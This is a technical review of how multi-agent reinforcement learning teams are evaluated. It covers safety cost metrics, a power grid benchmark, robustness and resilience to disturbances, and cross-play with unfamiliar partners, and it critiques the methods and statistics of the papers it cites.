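Suppose the cost limit is 25. Team A has no cost in 95 of its 100 test episodes and a cost of 400 in each of the other five, while team B has a cost of 24 in every episode.

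| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 20 | 24 |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 5% | 0% |
| Episodes with any cost | 5% | 100% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 400 | 24 |

Both teams pass the usual test, and team A has the better average even though one in 20 of its episodes goes badly wrong. Which team is safer depends on what the cost counts. Team B may be acceptable if each unit of cost is a moment slightly above a speed limit. But if each unit is a collision with a person, neither team is acceptable, and team B hurts someone in every episode.

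The phrase "violation rate" is also ambiguous, since team B's is 0% or 100% depending on whether a violation means exceeding the limit of 25 or having any unsafe event. A paper should say which it means. Five measures give a fuller picture between them:

- Expected cost is the average total per episode. It suits harms that add up, such as wear on equipment, and is what most algorithms try to control.
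- The violation rate is the share of episodes that break a limit. It treats a slight breach and a disaster alike, and confirming a very low rate takes thousands of episodes.
- Severity is the size of the breach, for example how far a line exceeds its capacity. The average over the worst episodes (CVaR) summarises it better than the overall mean.
- Violations during training count the unsafe events that occur while the team is still learning. They do little harm in a simulator but matter greatly if the team learns on a real system.
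- The safe success rate is the share of episodes in which the team reaches its goal without any violation.

Researchers normally calculate all of these measures in tests without disturbances, and a team that is safe in those tests may be unsafe when its sensors are noisy.

### Three stricter definitions of safety

Three papers from 2026 replace the limit on average total cost with stricter constraints. To see how these constraints differ, suppose robots must stay at least a metre apart. One team comes a centimetre too close for 20 steps, and another comes 30 centimetres too close for one step. If the cost counts unsafe steps, the first team's cost is 20 and the second's is 1.

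Zheng and colleagues measure the worst violation in each episode, so the first team scores 1 centimetre and the second scores 30. The cost rises only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far. For violations of 2, 5, 3 and 5 centimetres, the increases are 2, 3, 0 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 5. The increases are not discounted, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. The drawback is that the measure ignores duration, so a package that scrapes an obstacle for a whole episode has the same cost as one that touches it once to the same depth.

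*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires every agent to stay within its limits at every time step, a standard that both teams of robots would fail. In its method, HMM, a learned planner chooses short-term destinations, and a fixed controller adjusts each agent's movements to keep it far enough from others to brake in time. Guo and colleagues prove that this controller prevents collisions under certain assumptions, including continuous time. Real controllers act in discrete steps and agents do not see everything, so a few violations remain, affecting less than 2% of agents. Because the controller is not learned, it works from the start of training, when the other methods compared were still unsafe.

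Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, also forbid violations at any time, but they train the team to respect this rule instead of adding a fixed controller. Let c be the size of a violation, with zero or less meaning safe, and let z be a budget for the cost of the task itself, such as distance from a target. For each state, the algorithm estimates

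max{worst future value of c, future task cost − z}

This value is zero or less only if the team will stay safe and keep within the budget z. The algorithm looks for the smallest z that meets this condition. In tests on two particle tasks, setting z too low led to many more violations, and setting it too high raised the task cost. The definition is strict, but neural networks only approximate these values, so the violation rate still has to be measured. The paper plots that rate against task cost, which is more informative than its main learning curves, which combine task cost and collision penalties in a single reward.

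Zheng and colleagues report success and safety separately and together. The table shows their results for moving a package past one obstacle, averaged over six training runs with 500 test episodes each.

| Algorithm | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

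About a third of MAPPO-Lagrangian's episodes were successful and about a third were safe, but only 7% were both. In about four-fifths of its safe episodes, the package never arrived. MAPPO, which ignores the constraint, did at least as well on the combined measure. The combined rate can't be determined from the separate success and safety rates in the first two columns, which are compatible with any value from 0% to 33.4%.

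SafeDiSTL has a large lead, but it is the only method that uses the worst-violation cost or information from the simulator's equations, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. That information would be hard to obtain for many real systems. The lead also shrinks as the task gets harder. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 3.5% of episodes and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 2.2%, but SafeDiSTL had slightly more episodes with violations.

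Guo and colleagues' results also show why success should be reported alongside safety. When they removed the learned planner from HMM, leaving only the safety controller, 99.6% of agents in a drone task stayed safe but just 42.9% also reached their goals. With the planner, 99.8% stayed safe and 93.7% also reached their goals.

These percentages are not comparable with Zheng and colleagues' figures, because Guo and colleagues count agents instead of episodes. If 1% of agents are unsafe in a team of 21, the largest they tested, the share of episodes with a violation could be anywhere from 1%, if all the agents fail together, to 21%, if no two fail in the same episode. An operator who must stop the whole system after any collision needs the rate per episode.

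### A benchmark built with grid operators

Marchesini and colleagues' MARL2Grid-TR applies these ideas to power grids. The team developed it with transmission system operators and built it on the simulator of RTE, the French operator. It divides each grid into areas with strong internal connections and few links to the outside, much as operators do. The smallest grid has three agents, which control four, four and six substations. The middle grid has four agents, and the largest has 11. In the tasks that adjust power output, one of these agents sets the conventional generators across the whole grid, while the others manage renewable generators and batteries in their own areas.

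Each grid comes with two constrained versions of its tasks. Both use a shared cost:

- The supply constraint adds one to the cost at each step in which generation falls short of demand, and one at each step in which part of the grid is cut off. The limit is zero.
- The overload constraint adds one for each overloaded line at each step, and one when the simulator disconnects a line because of a lasting overload. The limit appears to be 50 per episode.

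An overload of 1% costs the same as one of 50%, so the overload constraint measures frequency and duration but not severity.

The main measure of success is survival, the fraction of an episode during which the grid keeps running. The table shows average survival on two years of test data. PPO is a single controller that observes the whole grid, and MASAC is a multi-agent version of the SAC algorithm.

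| Controller | 14 substations, rearranging connections | 118 substations, adjusting power output |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Hand-written rule | – | 0.34 |
| MAPPO | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| PPO | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| QPLEX | 0.04 | – |
| MASAC | – | 0.25 |
| Lagrangian MAPPO, supply constraint | 0.19 | – |
| Lagrangian MAPPO, overload constraint | 0.04 | – |
| Lagrangian PPO, supply constraint | 0.04 | – |
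| Lagrangian PPO, overload constraint | 0.01 | – |

Episodes on the smaller grid last up to 28 days. On average, MAPPO keeps the grid running for about 22 days, and doing nothing keeps it running for five. Lagrangian MAPPO, which adds a safety constraint, lasts about five days under the supply constraint, little better than doing nothing, and only about one day under the overload constraint. Marchesini and colleagues found that the constrained teams tended to settle on a single rearrangement of the grid, which left slightly more spare capacity on the lines.

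The experiment tested only one way of enforcing constraints, on the smallest grid and the harder type of task, so it does not show that constraints are incompatible with good grid control. Marchesini and colleagues did not test constrained algorithms on the tasks that involve adjusting power output, where ordinary MAPPO and PPO did well and a constrained version might have done better.

### Can a failing grid look safe?

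When the grid fails, the episode ends and the cost stops accumulating, so a bad team could look safe under the overload constraint. Suppose two teams each cause ten overloads a day. The team that keeps the grid running for 28 days has a cost of 280, which exceeds the limit of 50, while the team whose grid fails after 1.1 days has a cost of 11 and satisfies the constraint.

The training method could even encourage early failure. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, each extra step of survival adds a reward r to the score being maximized and subtracts λc, where c is the cost of that step. Once λc is greater than r, surviving longer lowers the score. If the team earns one point per step and causes ten overloads a day, this happens when λ passes about 29. The multiplier keeps rising while the average cost is above the limit, so it could reach that level.

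Marchesini and colleagues did not test for this effect, but their results are consistent with it. The overload version survived for less time than the supply version despite having the looser limit. Losing the grid itself violates the supply constraint, so that version has no similar incentive to fail early. Poor learning could also explain the result, since QPLEX, which had no constraint, also scored only 0.04. Marchesini and colleagues note that early random actions in these tasks often lead to states from which the grid cannot recover.

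Early endings distort the supply cost in a different way. A violation ends the episode, so the total can hardly exceed two, however early the grid fails. An average cost of about one looks small on a graph, but it would mean that almost every episode ended in failure. Lagrangian MAPPO's average survival is 0.19, so at least 81% of its episodes must have ended early, which under the benchmark's rules means that an area was cut off or demand went unmet. If the simulator counts the final step, all of those episodes broke the limit of zero. Marchesini and colleagues nevertheless describe the constrained algorithms as having "promising constraint satisfaction results".

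Two changes would prevent these misreadings. Researchers could divide the overload cost by the number of steps survived, which would give both teams in the example a score of ten overloads a day. They could also count every step after a grid failure as a violation, so that failing early could never reduce the total.

### Why doing nothing belongs in the table

A controller that does nothing is a useful baseline because it shows how much of a team's safety could come from inactivity. In many tasks, doing nothing is perfectly safe. If Zheng and colleagues' robots never pushed the package, it would never hit the obstacle, and their safety rate would be 100%, compared with SafeDiSTL's 82%. A motionless robot would also incur no cost on any of the velocity tasks. Some MuJoCo robots earn reward just for staying upright, so without this baseline it is unclear how much of MAPPO-Lagrangian's 2,423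 points on the Ant task came from moving.

On a power grid, doing nothing is dangerous, and a no-control baseline shows whether the agents help at all. Lagrangian MAPPO scored 0.19, only slightly above the 0.18 scored with no control. Simple rules are useful baselines for the same reason. On the largest grid, MASAC assisted by a hand-written rule scored 0.25, while the rule by itself scored 0.34.

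Task success, safety and the do-nothing baseline need to appear in the same table, for the same test episodes. MARL2Grid-TR has everything needed for this, but its published results give MAPPO's survival and the spare capacity it left on the lines without its cost under either constraint, so readers can't tell how many overloads accompanied its score of 0.79. An operator would learn more from the share of month-long episodes in which the grid survived to the end and stayed within its overload limit, with the same figure for the do-nothing baseline.

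## Does good teamwork in training predict robustness and recovery?

Teams that work well in normal conditions also tend to cope with mild disturbances, but their normal performance is a much weaker predictor of how they will cope with severe ones. The main evidence comes from a large 2025 study of robots, traffic and power networks. Its results also suggest that a team that tolerates faulty sensors may not tolerate faulty actions. The study measured only return, and later work has found that a disturbed team can keep earning a normal return while its safety cost rises.

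### Two definitions

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that MARL papers often use "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably. They define both for a joint policy π that has finished training. Let u be a disturbance drawn from a set U, let s₀ be a normal starting state, and let sᵤ be a state in which the disturbance leaves the team at time tᵤ. Then:

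- Robustness is E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | s₀, π, u], averaged over U. This is the expected return from a normal start while the disturbance is active.
- Resilience is E[Σ_{t ≥ tᵤ} γᵗ rₜ | sᵤ, π], averaged over U. This is the expected return from the disturbed state after the disturbance has stopped.

The paper's example is a city's power grid. Robustness covers how well the grid runs despite sensor noise and how much service it keeps during an earthquake. Resilience covers how well it returns to normal operation afterwards.

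Both quantities measure return, not how much it drops. If noise cuts team A's return from 100 to 70 and leaves team B's at 60, team A counts as more robust even though only its return fell. An operator who values predictable behaviour would also want to see the drop.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with pairs of quadrotors, small drones with four rotors. In one task, where each drone had its own goal, the team was resilient but not robust. While small errors in the observations pushed both drones towards bad actions, they got close to their goals but kept drifting off them. Once the errors stopped, they reached the goals accurately.

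In the other task, two drones shared a goal among obstacles. When the researchers added more and larger obstacles, the drones still reached the goal with only minor collisions. But when they started from a disturbed state close to the goal, one accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and both then struggled to settle, so the team was robust but not resilient. Li and colleagues think the policy could not distinguish the new situation from similar ones in training that needed a different response. (An appendix to the paper swaps the headings of the two cases.)

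The second case also shows a weakness in the resilience test. Each team appears to start its recovery from wherever its own disturbed episode left it. A team that resists a disturbance well gets an easier start, so its resilience score partly measures robustness. Starting every team from the same set of disturbed states would separate the two properties.

### Eighteen tasks and 13 disturbances

Li and colleagues tested MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, an algorithm related to MAPPO in which every agent has its own network. Their four environments, which they call "real-world", are simulators built around real robots or real data.

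| Environment | Tasks | What the agents control | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands that push, stack, turn or catch objects | about 80 |
| Quadrotors | 6 | Drones that fly to goals, some among obstacles | about 1,600 |
| Traffic | 3 | Signals on a grid of streets, or cars following a leader | about 1,000 |
| Voltage | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 solar installations on a local power network | about 200 |

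They then disturbed the trained teams in 13 ways:

- Six disturbances altered observations. The errors were random, or the ones that would change an agent's action most at that step, or the output of an attacker that had itself learned by trial and error. Each type affected either all agents slightly (a size of 0.1) or one agent more strongly (0.2).
- Six disturbances altered actions. An agent sometimes took a random action, the action that looked worst at that moment, or the choice of a learned attacker. Each type affected either all agents 10% of the time or one agent 20% of the time, though an appendix gives the learned attacker full control of its one agent.
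- One disturbance changed the environment, for example the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity. Li and colleagues sampled 50 episodes with different conditions and reported the worst.

The score for the last disturbance is the hardest to interpret. It is the worst of 50 results, whereas the definition of robustness uses an average. Some of the changes also affect the scoring instead of the physical conditions. In the quadrotor tasks, the collision penalty can vary. In the voltage tasks, the upper limit can fall to 0.705 and the lower limit can rise to 1.25, where 1 is the nominal voltage. If the simulator draws the two limits independently, the lower limit will exceed the upper one in some episodes, and no controller could satisfy both. A low score on this test may therefore be weak evidence about the team.

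### Where the 82,620 evaluations come from

Li and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time from a default configuration, for instance doubling the size of the networks or switching to another learning rate. They report 34 configurations, and calculate the size of the study as

5 seeds × 27 settings × 18 tasks × 34 configurations = 82,620

The 27 settings are one test without disturbance, 13 tests of robustness and 13 of resilience. The work took about 230,000 GPU-hours.

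The calculation has no factor for the three algorithms. Li and colleagues list options that give 24 configurations for MADDPG, 23 for MAPPO and 22 for HAPPO, 69 in total, so it is unclear what the figure of 34 covers.

More importantly, by the same arithmetic, the 82,620 evaluations come from only 3,060 training runs (5 × 18 × 34), each tested 27 times, so they are not independent. Every result for a given task, algorithm and configuration rests on five runs, half the number in the 2022 protocol. A failure that affects one run in ten would be absent from all five 59% of the time. Although the study is strong evidence about broad patterns across tasks, it is weak evidence about the reliability of any one configuration.

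### Good teamwork helps less as disturbances grow

Across algorithms and configurations, teams with higher normal returns generally had higher returns during and after disturbances, but this relationship weakened steadily as disturbances became more damaging. Li and colleagues measured how strongly normal return correlated with robustness and with resilience under each disturbance. They then compared the strength of these correlations with the share of performance that the disturbance destroyed, and found an absolute correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Under severe disturbances, robustness and resilience were also only weakly related to each other.

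Normal return predicts robustness to mild disturbances partly because small losses rarely change how teams rank. If three teams have normal returns of 100, 90 and 80, and a little noise lowers each return by two to four points, their order can't change. If a severe disturbance lowers the returns by 10 to 70 points, the order depends mostly on the losses. The range of configurations probably strengthens the relationship too, because a team that learned badly under an unsuitable learning rate will do badly in every test. The useful finding is therefore how much the relationship weakens under severe disturbances, which operators most need to know about.

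*SIGMA* (2026), which introduces a method for teams with noisy observations, provides some independent support. On SMAC, all the compared methods were competitive with little or no noise, but the gaps between them widened as the noise grew, and QMIX deteriorated badly. SMAC is an awkward benchmark for this test because a team that follows a timed routine can ignore its observations and so appear robust.

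Disturbed actions were the one notable exception to this pattern. For them, the link between severity and predictability was weak (0.37 for robustness), mainly because MADDPG was unusually robust to these disturbances. Without MADDPG, the figure rose to 0.69. Overall, no algorithm was significantly more robust or resilient than the others, but MADDPG performed better with disturbed actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO with disturbed observations.

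Li and colleagues plausibly attribute MADDPG's strength to the random noise it adds to agents' actions throughout training, which gives its teams practice with actions that go wrong. Their explanation for the other two algorithms is less convincing because they credit the centralised critic, which MADDPG also has.

### Robustness to one disturbance is a poor guide to another

Li and colleagues next asked whether a team that withstands one disturbance also withstands the other 12. They found that correlations between pairs of disturbances were significantly lower across different kinds (observations, actions and environment) than within a kind. They also found a significant difference between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. They conclude that robustness does not generalise across kinds of disturbance, or between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all.

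The evidence for a difference between kinds of disturbance is stronger than the evidence for a difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing the whole team. The reported statistics imply that the tests used 156 correlations for the first comparison and 144 for the second. But 13 disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs, and the 12 that come in single-agent and whole-team versions form 66, so each pair appears to have been counted twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between kinds would remain significant, but the difference between one agent and the whole team probably would not. The single-agent disturbances were also stronger, so the second comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of agents disturbed from the effect of the disturbance's strength.

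Li and colleagues describe the three kinds of disturbance as "uncorrelated", which overstates even the better-supported finding. Their test shows only that the correlations between kinds are lower, not that they are zero. For a power grid, a good result with noisy meters is therefore some evidence about how the agents will cope with a faulty switch, but not enough to skip testing them with one.

Earlier methods had both problems. Li and colleagues cite EIR-MAPPO, which trains teams to withstand bad actions but leaves them vulnerable to bad observations, and M3DDPG, whose teams withstand small disturbances to all agents but fail under a large disturbance to a single agent.

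### How much did hyperparameters matter?

In nine of the 18 tasks, the choice of hyperparameters affected results more than the choice of algorithm. This fits the earlier evidence that tuning explains much of the apparent progress in the field. However, Li and colleagues tested only three algorithms, two of them closely related, and tried more than 20 configurations of each, including some that were likely to do badly. A wider range of algorithms or a narrower range of settings might have reversed the result in some tasks.

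Several of their recommendations contradict standard practice. On average, results improved without generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a way of judging actions that blends actual rewards with the critic's predictions. Results also improved without PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets, although Yu and colleagues had found that rescaling made MAPPO more consistent on some SMAC maps. Giving each agent its own network usually helped, as did a higher learning rate for the critic and Leaky ReLU, a slight variation on the standard function inside each artificial neuron.

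These are averages over 18 tasks, and Li and colleagues' own checks show that they can be very misleading elsewhere. On a simulated running robot with six agents, turning off GAE cut MAPPO's return from 19,273 to 6,629, and turning off PopArt cut it to 8,876. Using separate networks raised the return to 28,280 on that robot but lowered it from 18.6 to 11.6 on the SMAC map 3m.

The recommendations may not work well together either. Li and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each setting contributed when they combined the best settings for each task. Turning off PopArt had the largest positive weight, but Leaky ReLU and turning off GAE both had significantly negative weights. Adopting the whole list could therefore give worse results than adopting part of it.

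### Are the gains from tuning real?

By choosing the best settings for each task, Li and colleagues report average improvements of 52.60% in normal performance, 34.78% in robustness and 60.34% in resilience. Each percentage is a share of what default training had achieved:

improvement = (tuned return − default return) / (default return − untrained return)

If an untrained team earns 20 and the default team earns 100, a 34.78% improvement means a return of about 128, not 35% fewer failures. Because the percentage is calculated by dividing by the gain from default training, it becomes very large when that gain is tiny. This may be why changing a single setting could alter robustness by as much as 1,123% on one task. Li and colleagues capped extreme values before averaging.

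A larger problem is that they chose the settings by the sum of normal performance, robustness and resilience, then reported improvements in the same three quantities. They report no tests on disturbances, seeds or tasks that they hadn't used to choose the settings.

Chance alone can produce an apparent gain here. Suppose 23 configurations are equally good, and returns vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With five runs each, the best average will typically be about 17 points above the true average. Li and colleagues don't report how they chose their final configuration, so it is unclear whether this affected the reported gains. Most of the inflation would disappear if they picked the best value of each setting and then trained only that combination from scratch, but it would remain if they tried several combinations and reported the best.

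The choice of checkpoint shows the same problem more clearly. The paper uses "early stopping" to mean testing the team regularly during training and saving the version with the highest total for the three qualities. Li and colleagues note that this version is never worse than the final one, but that is guaranteed when the same tests are used to select and score it. They credit early stopping with gains of 2.85% in normal performance, 13.62% in robustness and 2.48% in resilience. Retesting the saved teams on new episodes, as the 2022 protocol requires, would show how much of these gains is real.

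A further experiment suggests that the gains are not all due to chance. Li and colleagues applied their chosen settings to ERNIE, a separate method for training robust teams. Compared with ERNIE's defaults, the chosen settings improved normal performance by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. These were new training runs with a different method, so settings that had scored well only by chance should not have helped.

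But the tasks and disturbances were the same as those used for the selection. If robustness to one kind of disturbance poorly predicts robustness to another, as the same study found, tuning against 13 disturbances may not help with a new one. To find out, researchers could tune with disturbed observations and changed environments, and save disturbed actions for the final test.

### Other ways to measure recovery

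A return from a disturbed state does not show how long recovery took. Infrastructure researchers often measure the whole disruption instead, by adding up the lost performance from its start until full recovery:

loss = Σₜ (normal performance at time t − actual performance at time t)

*Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026) explains why this measure is hard to train on. The measure is a single number computed at the end of an episode, so agents get little information about which actions helped. Designers therefore reward agents at each step for something related to resilience, but this reward is not guaranteed to match the measure. So a high training return is weak evidence of good recovery, even when the designer chose the reward with recovery in mind.

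The total can also hide differences in how a system fails. Suppose one team's grid drops to 40% of normal service for two hours, and another's drops to 90% for 12 hours. Both have the same total loss, but a hospital would much prefer the second grid. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares each disturbed episode with an undisturbed one and marks the onset, the worst point and the end of recovery, which separates depth from duration. It also tracks how unequally the agents share resources. On a grid, a similar measure would reveal a neighbourhood that still had no power after total supply had recovered.

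Recovery takes effort as well as time. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures the extra work needed to return to acceptable performance, relative to the work that remained when the disruption began. Two teams might both restore a grid within an hour, one with three switching operations and the other with 40. Because there is no agreed measure of resilience, a claim that one algorithm is "more resilient" than another means little without a definition.

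### What earlier test suites cover

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced MARLSafe in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They describe it as the first robustness test for cooperative MARL to cover several kinds of attack. They tested QMIX and MAPPO on two StarCraft maps, with 32 games per test. The table shows the percentage of games won.

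| Test | QMIX, 2s3z | MAPPO, 2s3z | QMIX, 11m | MAPPO, 11m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Altered observations | 9 | 66 | 0 | 31 |
| A tenth of rewards reversed in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced by a traitor | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

So near-perfect teams became nearly useless in most of the tests. The smaller differences deserve less weight. Guo and colleagues infer from the last row that QMIX may be more robust than MAPPO to a traitor, but the 6% win rate comes from only two wins in 32 games.

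The traitor test also needs a control that replaces one agent with an idle unit, to show how much of the damage comes from the traitor's behaviour. A traitor misleads its teammates and also leaves them one fighter short. Guo and colleagues argue that the missing fighter is not the main cause of the damage, because ten marines under MARL control can normally beat 11 enemies. But those ten had trained as a team of ten, while the marines in this test had trained as a team of 11.

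*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a much broader benchmark, with over 60 tasks. It can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment, either at random or deliberately, at every step or only occasionally. Most of the tasks involve a single agent, however. The multi-agent tasks come from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, and for these the published list includes disturbances to observations, actions and rewards but not to the environment. The multi-agent experiments tested MAPPO and IPPO on one running robot controlled by two agents, with five seeds.

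Returns fell more when Gu and colleagues disturbed both agents than when they disturbed only part of the team. These teams had trained with the disturbances present. In single-agent tests, performance dropped faster when the disturbance was first introduced after training. The two procedures measure different things, so a robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

| | MARLSafe | Robust-Gymnasium, multi-agent tasks | Li and colleagues |
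|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actions | One traitor | Yes | Yes |
| Environment | No | No | Yes |
| Separate test of recovery | No | No | Yes |
| Safety cost | No | No | No |
| Tasks in the team experiments | 2 | 1 | 18 |

All three also leave out communication failures, which matter in Li and colleagues' traffic tasks because agents there receive messages from their neighbours. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) fills part of this gap by testing delayed and lost messages and sudden drops in bandwidth. The paper notes that researchers nearly always evaluate cooperative systems as if communication were instant and perfect.

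### A normal return can hide a safety failure

None of the three compared safety costs for disturbed teams. Robust-Gymnasium includes safety constraints only in single-robot tasks. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues added noise to the cost signal during training, and one of the two constrained algorithms deteriorated quickly. This is a realistic concern for any algorithm that relies on a measured cost to detect when it is violating a constraint.

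Robustness tests need to record safety cost as well as return. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found that perturbed observations can raise the safety cost of teams trained under constraints while their reward stays normal. A test that recorded only return would pass such a team. Li and colleagues' voltage tasks have this gap, because the voltage limit appears only as an averaged penalty within the reward.

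Robustness can also be built into the definition of a safety limit. The usual constraint, J_C(π) ≤ d, limits the expected cost in normal conditions. The stricter version requires J_C(π, u) ≤ d for every disturbance u in the set. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) adopts a requirement of this kind, on the grounds that outside actors can break constraints that seem satisfied in normal conditions. The requirement covers only the disturbances in the set, so a team that meets the limit for every level of sensor noise may still break it when a switch fails.

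*TCRL* (2026), a single-agent method for keeping within cost limits under attack, reports reward and cost together. Across four tasks, it cut cost by a factor of up to 190.77 and raised reward by a factor of up to 1.34. The cost reduction would be more useful alongside the cost limit, since a 190-fold reduction may bring a system within its limit if cost falls from 1,900 to 10, but may make no practical difference if it falls from 1.9 to 0.01.

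### A minimum set of disturbances

A basic robustness test for a team should include a disturbance from each of four groups:

- Observations: random sensor noise, and errors that someone has chosen to cause harm.
- Actions: commands that fail or go wrong, including one agent that stops working. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) trains teams with such malfunctions, so they would also make a fair test of its method.
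- Environment: physical changes such as a lost power line or higher demand, with the scoring rules held fixed.
- Communication: late or missing messages, if the agents exchange any.

Unfamiliar partners need a separate test, because such a partner may work perfectly and simply follow different conventions.

Each disturbance needs at least three levels of severity, since rankings at a mild level may not hold at a severe one. Disturbances to observations, actions and messages also need a single-agent and a whole-team version of the same strength. With one disturbance per group, this makes 21 disturbed settings, plus one normal setting for comparison. Switching the disturbance off partway through each episode would also test recovery.

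At 320 episodes per setting, the whole test takes 7,040 episodes. For a voltage task with 240 steps per episode, that is about 1.7 million steps, less than a tenth of what the 2022 protocol allows for training MAPPO. For a grid with month-long episodes, it is about 57 million steps, nearly three times what the protocol allows. Learned attackers would add to these totals, because each must be trained separately. A group without enough compute for the full test could drop the middle level of severity before dropping a whole kind of disturbance.

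For every setting, evaluators should report the return, safety cost and violation rate both during and after the disturbance, as well as the time to recover and the share of episodes in which the team never recovered. They should exclude at least one kind of disturbance from tuning and checkpoint selection, to test how the team copes with something its designers did not prepare it for.

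## Does a trained team still work when its partners change?

A trained team often does not work when its partners change. Agents that train together can come to rely on habits that only they share, so the team's score is a poor guide to how well each agent will work with unfamiliar partners. Methods for this have improved quickly, and by November 2026 programs written by language models were cooperating well on tasks where earlier methods had failed. But the results still depend heavily on which partners researchers choose for the test.

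### Two equally good solutions

In the earlier example, two agents sit on either side of an overloaded border line, and exactly one of them must act. "West acts" and "east acts" work equally well, and both agents choose at random at the start of training. If the west agent happens to act slightly more often, the east agent gets more reward by waiting. The more the east agent waits, the more the west agent gains by acting, so the pair soon settles on "west acts". With another random seed, the pair can settle on "east acts" instead.

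Suppose training runs 1 and 2 settle on "west acts" and runs 3 and 4 on "east acts". The cross-play matrix below shows the score for every pairing of west and east agents.

| | East agent from run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West agent from run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, where both agents come from the same run. The cross-play score is the average of all the other cells. For R runs of a two-agent algorithm, where J is the expected return and πᵣ¹ and πᵣ² are the two agents from run r:

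self-play = (1/R) Σᵣ J(πᵣ¹, πᵣ²)

cross-play = (1/(R(R − 1))) Σ_{r≠s} J(πᵣ¹, πₛ²)

Here self-play is 1 and cross-play is 4/12, or 0.33. The matrix is more informative than this average because it shows that four of the 12 mixed pairs succeed completely and eight fail completely. Too few runs can hide these failures. If both conventions are equally likely, four runs have a one-in-eight chance of all settling on the same one, which would make cross-play look perfect. With ten runs, the chance is one in 512.

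### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents zero-shot coordination as a problem faced by rival designers, such as companies whose self-driving cars will meet on the road. The designers can agree on a learning algorithm but not on the strategies it produces, and their agents must cooperate at the first meeting. Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader problem, in which the partner may come from a different algorithm or be a person, and the agent can often learn about the partner as they work together.

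Other-Play addresses the first problem. In its introductory example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two strangers match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where φ is a random relabelling of things that are interchangeable in the task. Each agent trains with a partner for whom the nine equal levers have different names, so "the third lever" cannot become a convention. Only the 0.9 lever stands out to both, and strangers who choose it earn 0.9.

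The border-line game has no such safe option. If nothing distinguishes the two areas, the best each agent can do is act half the time, and the pair succeeds half the time. To do better, the designers would have to agree on a rule in advance, such as that the western area acts first.

In a harder test, Hu and colleagues trained 12 versions of each algorithm to play Hanabi, with different seeds and network designs. The leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with its own partner but 2.52 in cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Other-Play barely changed the self-play scores.

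They then recruited 20 people from a board-game club. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points with them. A self-play agent averaged 9.15, although it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Good cross-play scores within one algorithm therefore don't show that an agent will work with people.

Other-Play also needs its designer to list the interchangeable parts of the task. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that even then, several incompatible solutions can be equally good by Other-Play's own measure, and that Other-Play has no consistent way to choose among them.

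### What was wrong with Overcooked

A cross-play score can be low even when the agents' conventions are compatible. An unfamiliar partner may follow a compatible plan but leave a plate on an unusual counter, and an agent that has never seen a plate there may stop working. Gessler and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar situations like this caused most cross-play failures in the original Overcooked. They trained ten pairs in the ordinary way and ten with episodes that started from a wider range of situations. The table shows self-play scores followed by cross-play scores.

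| Layout | Ordinary training | Wider range of starting situations |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

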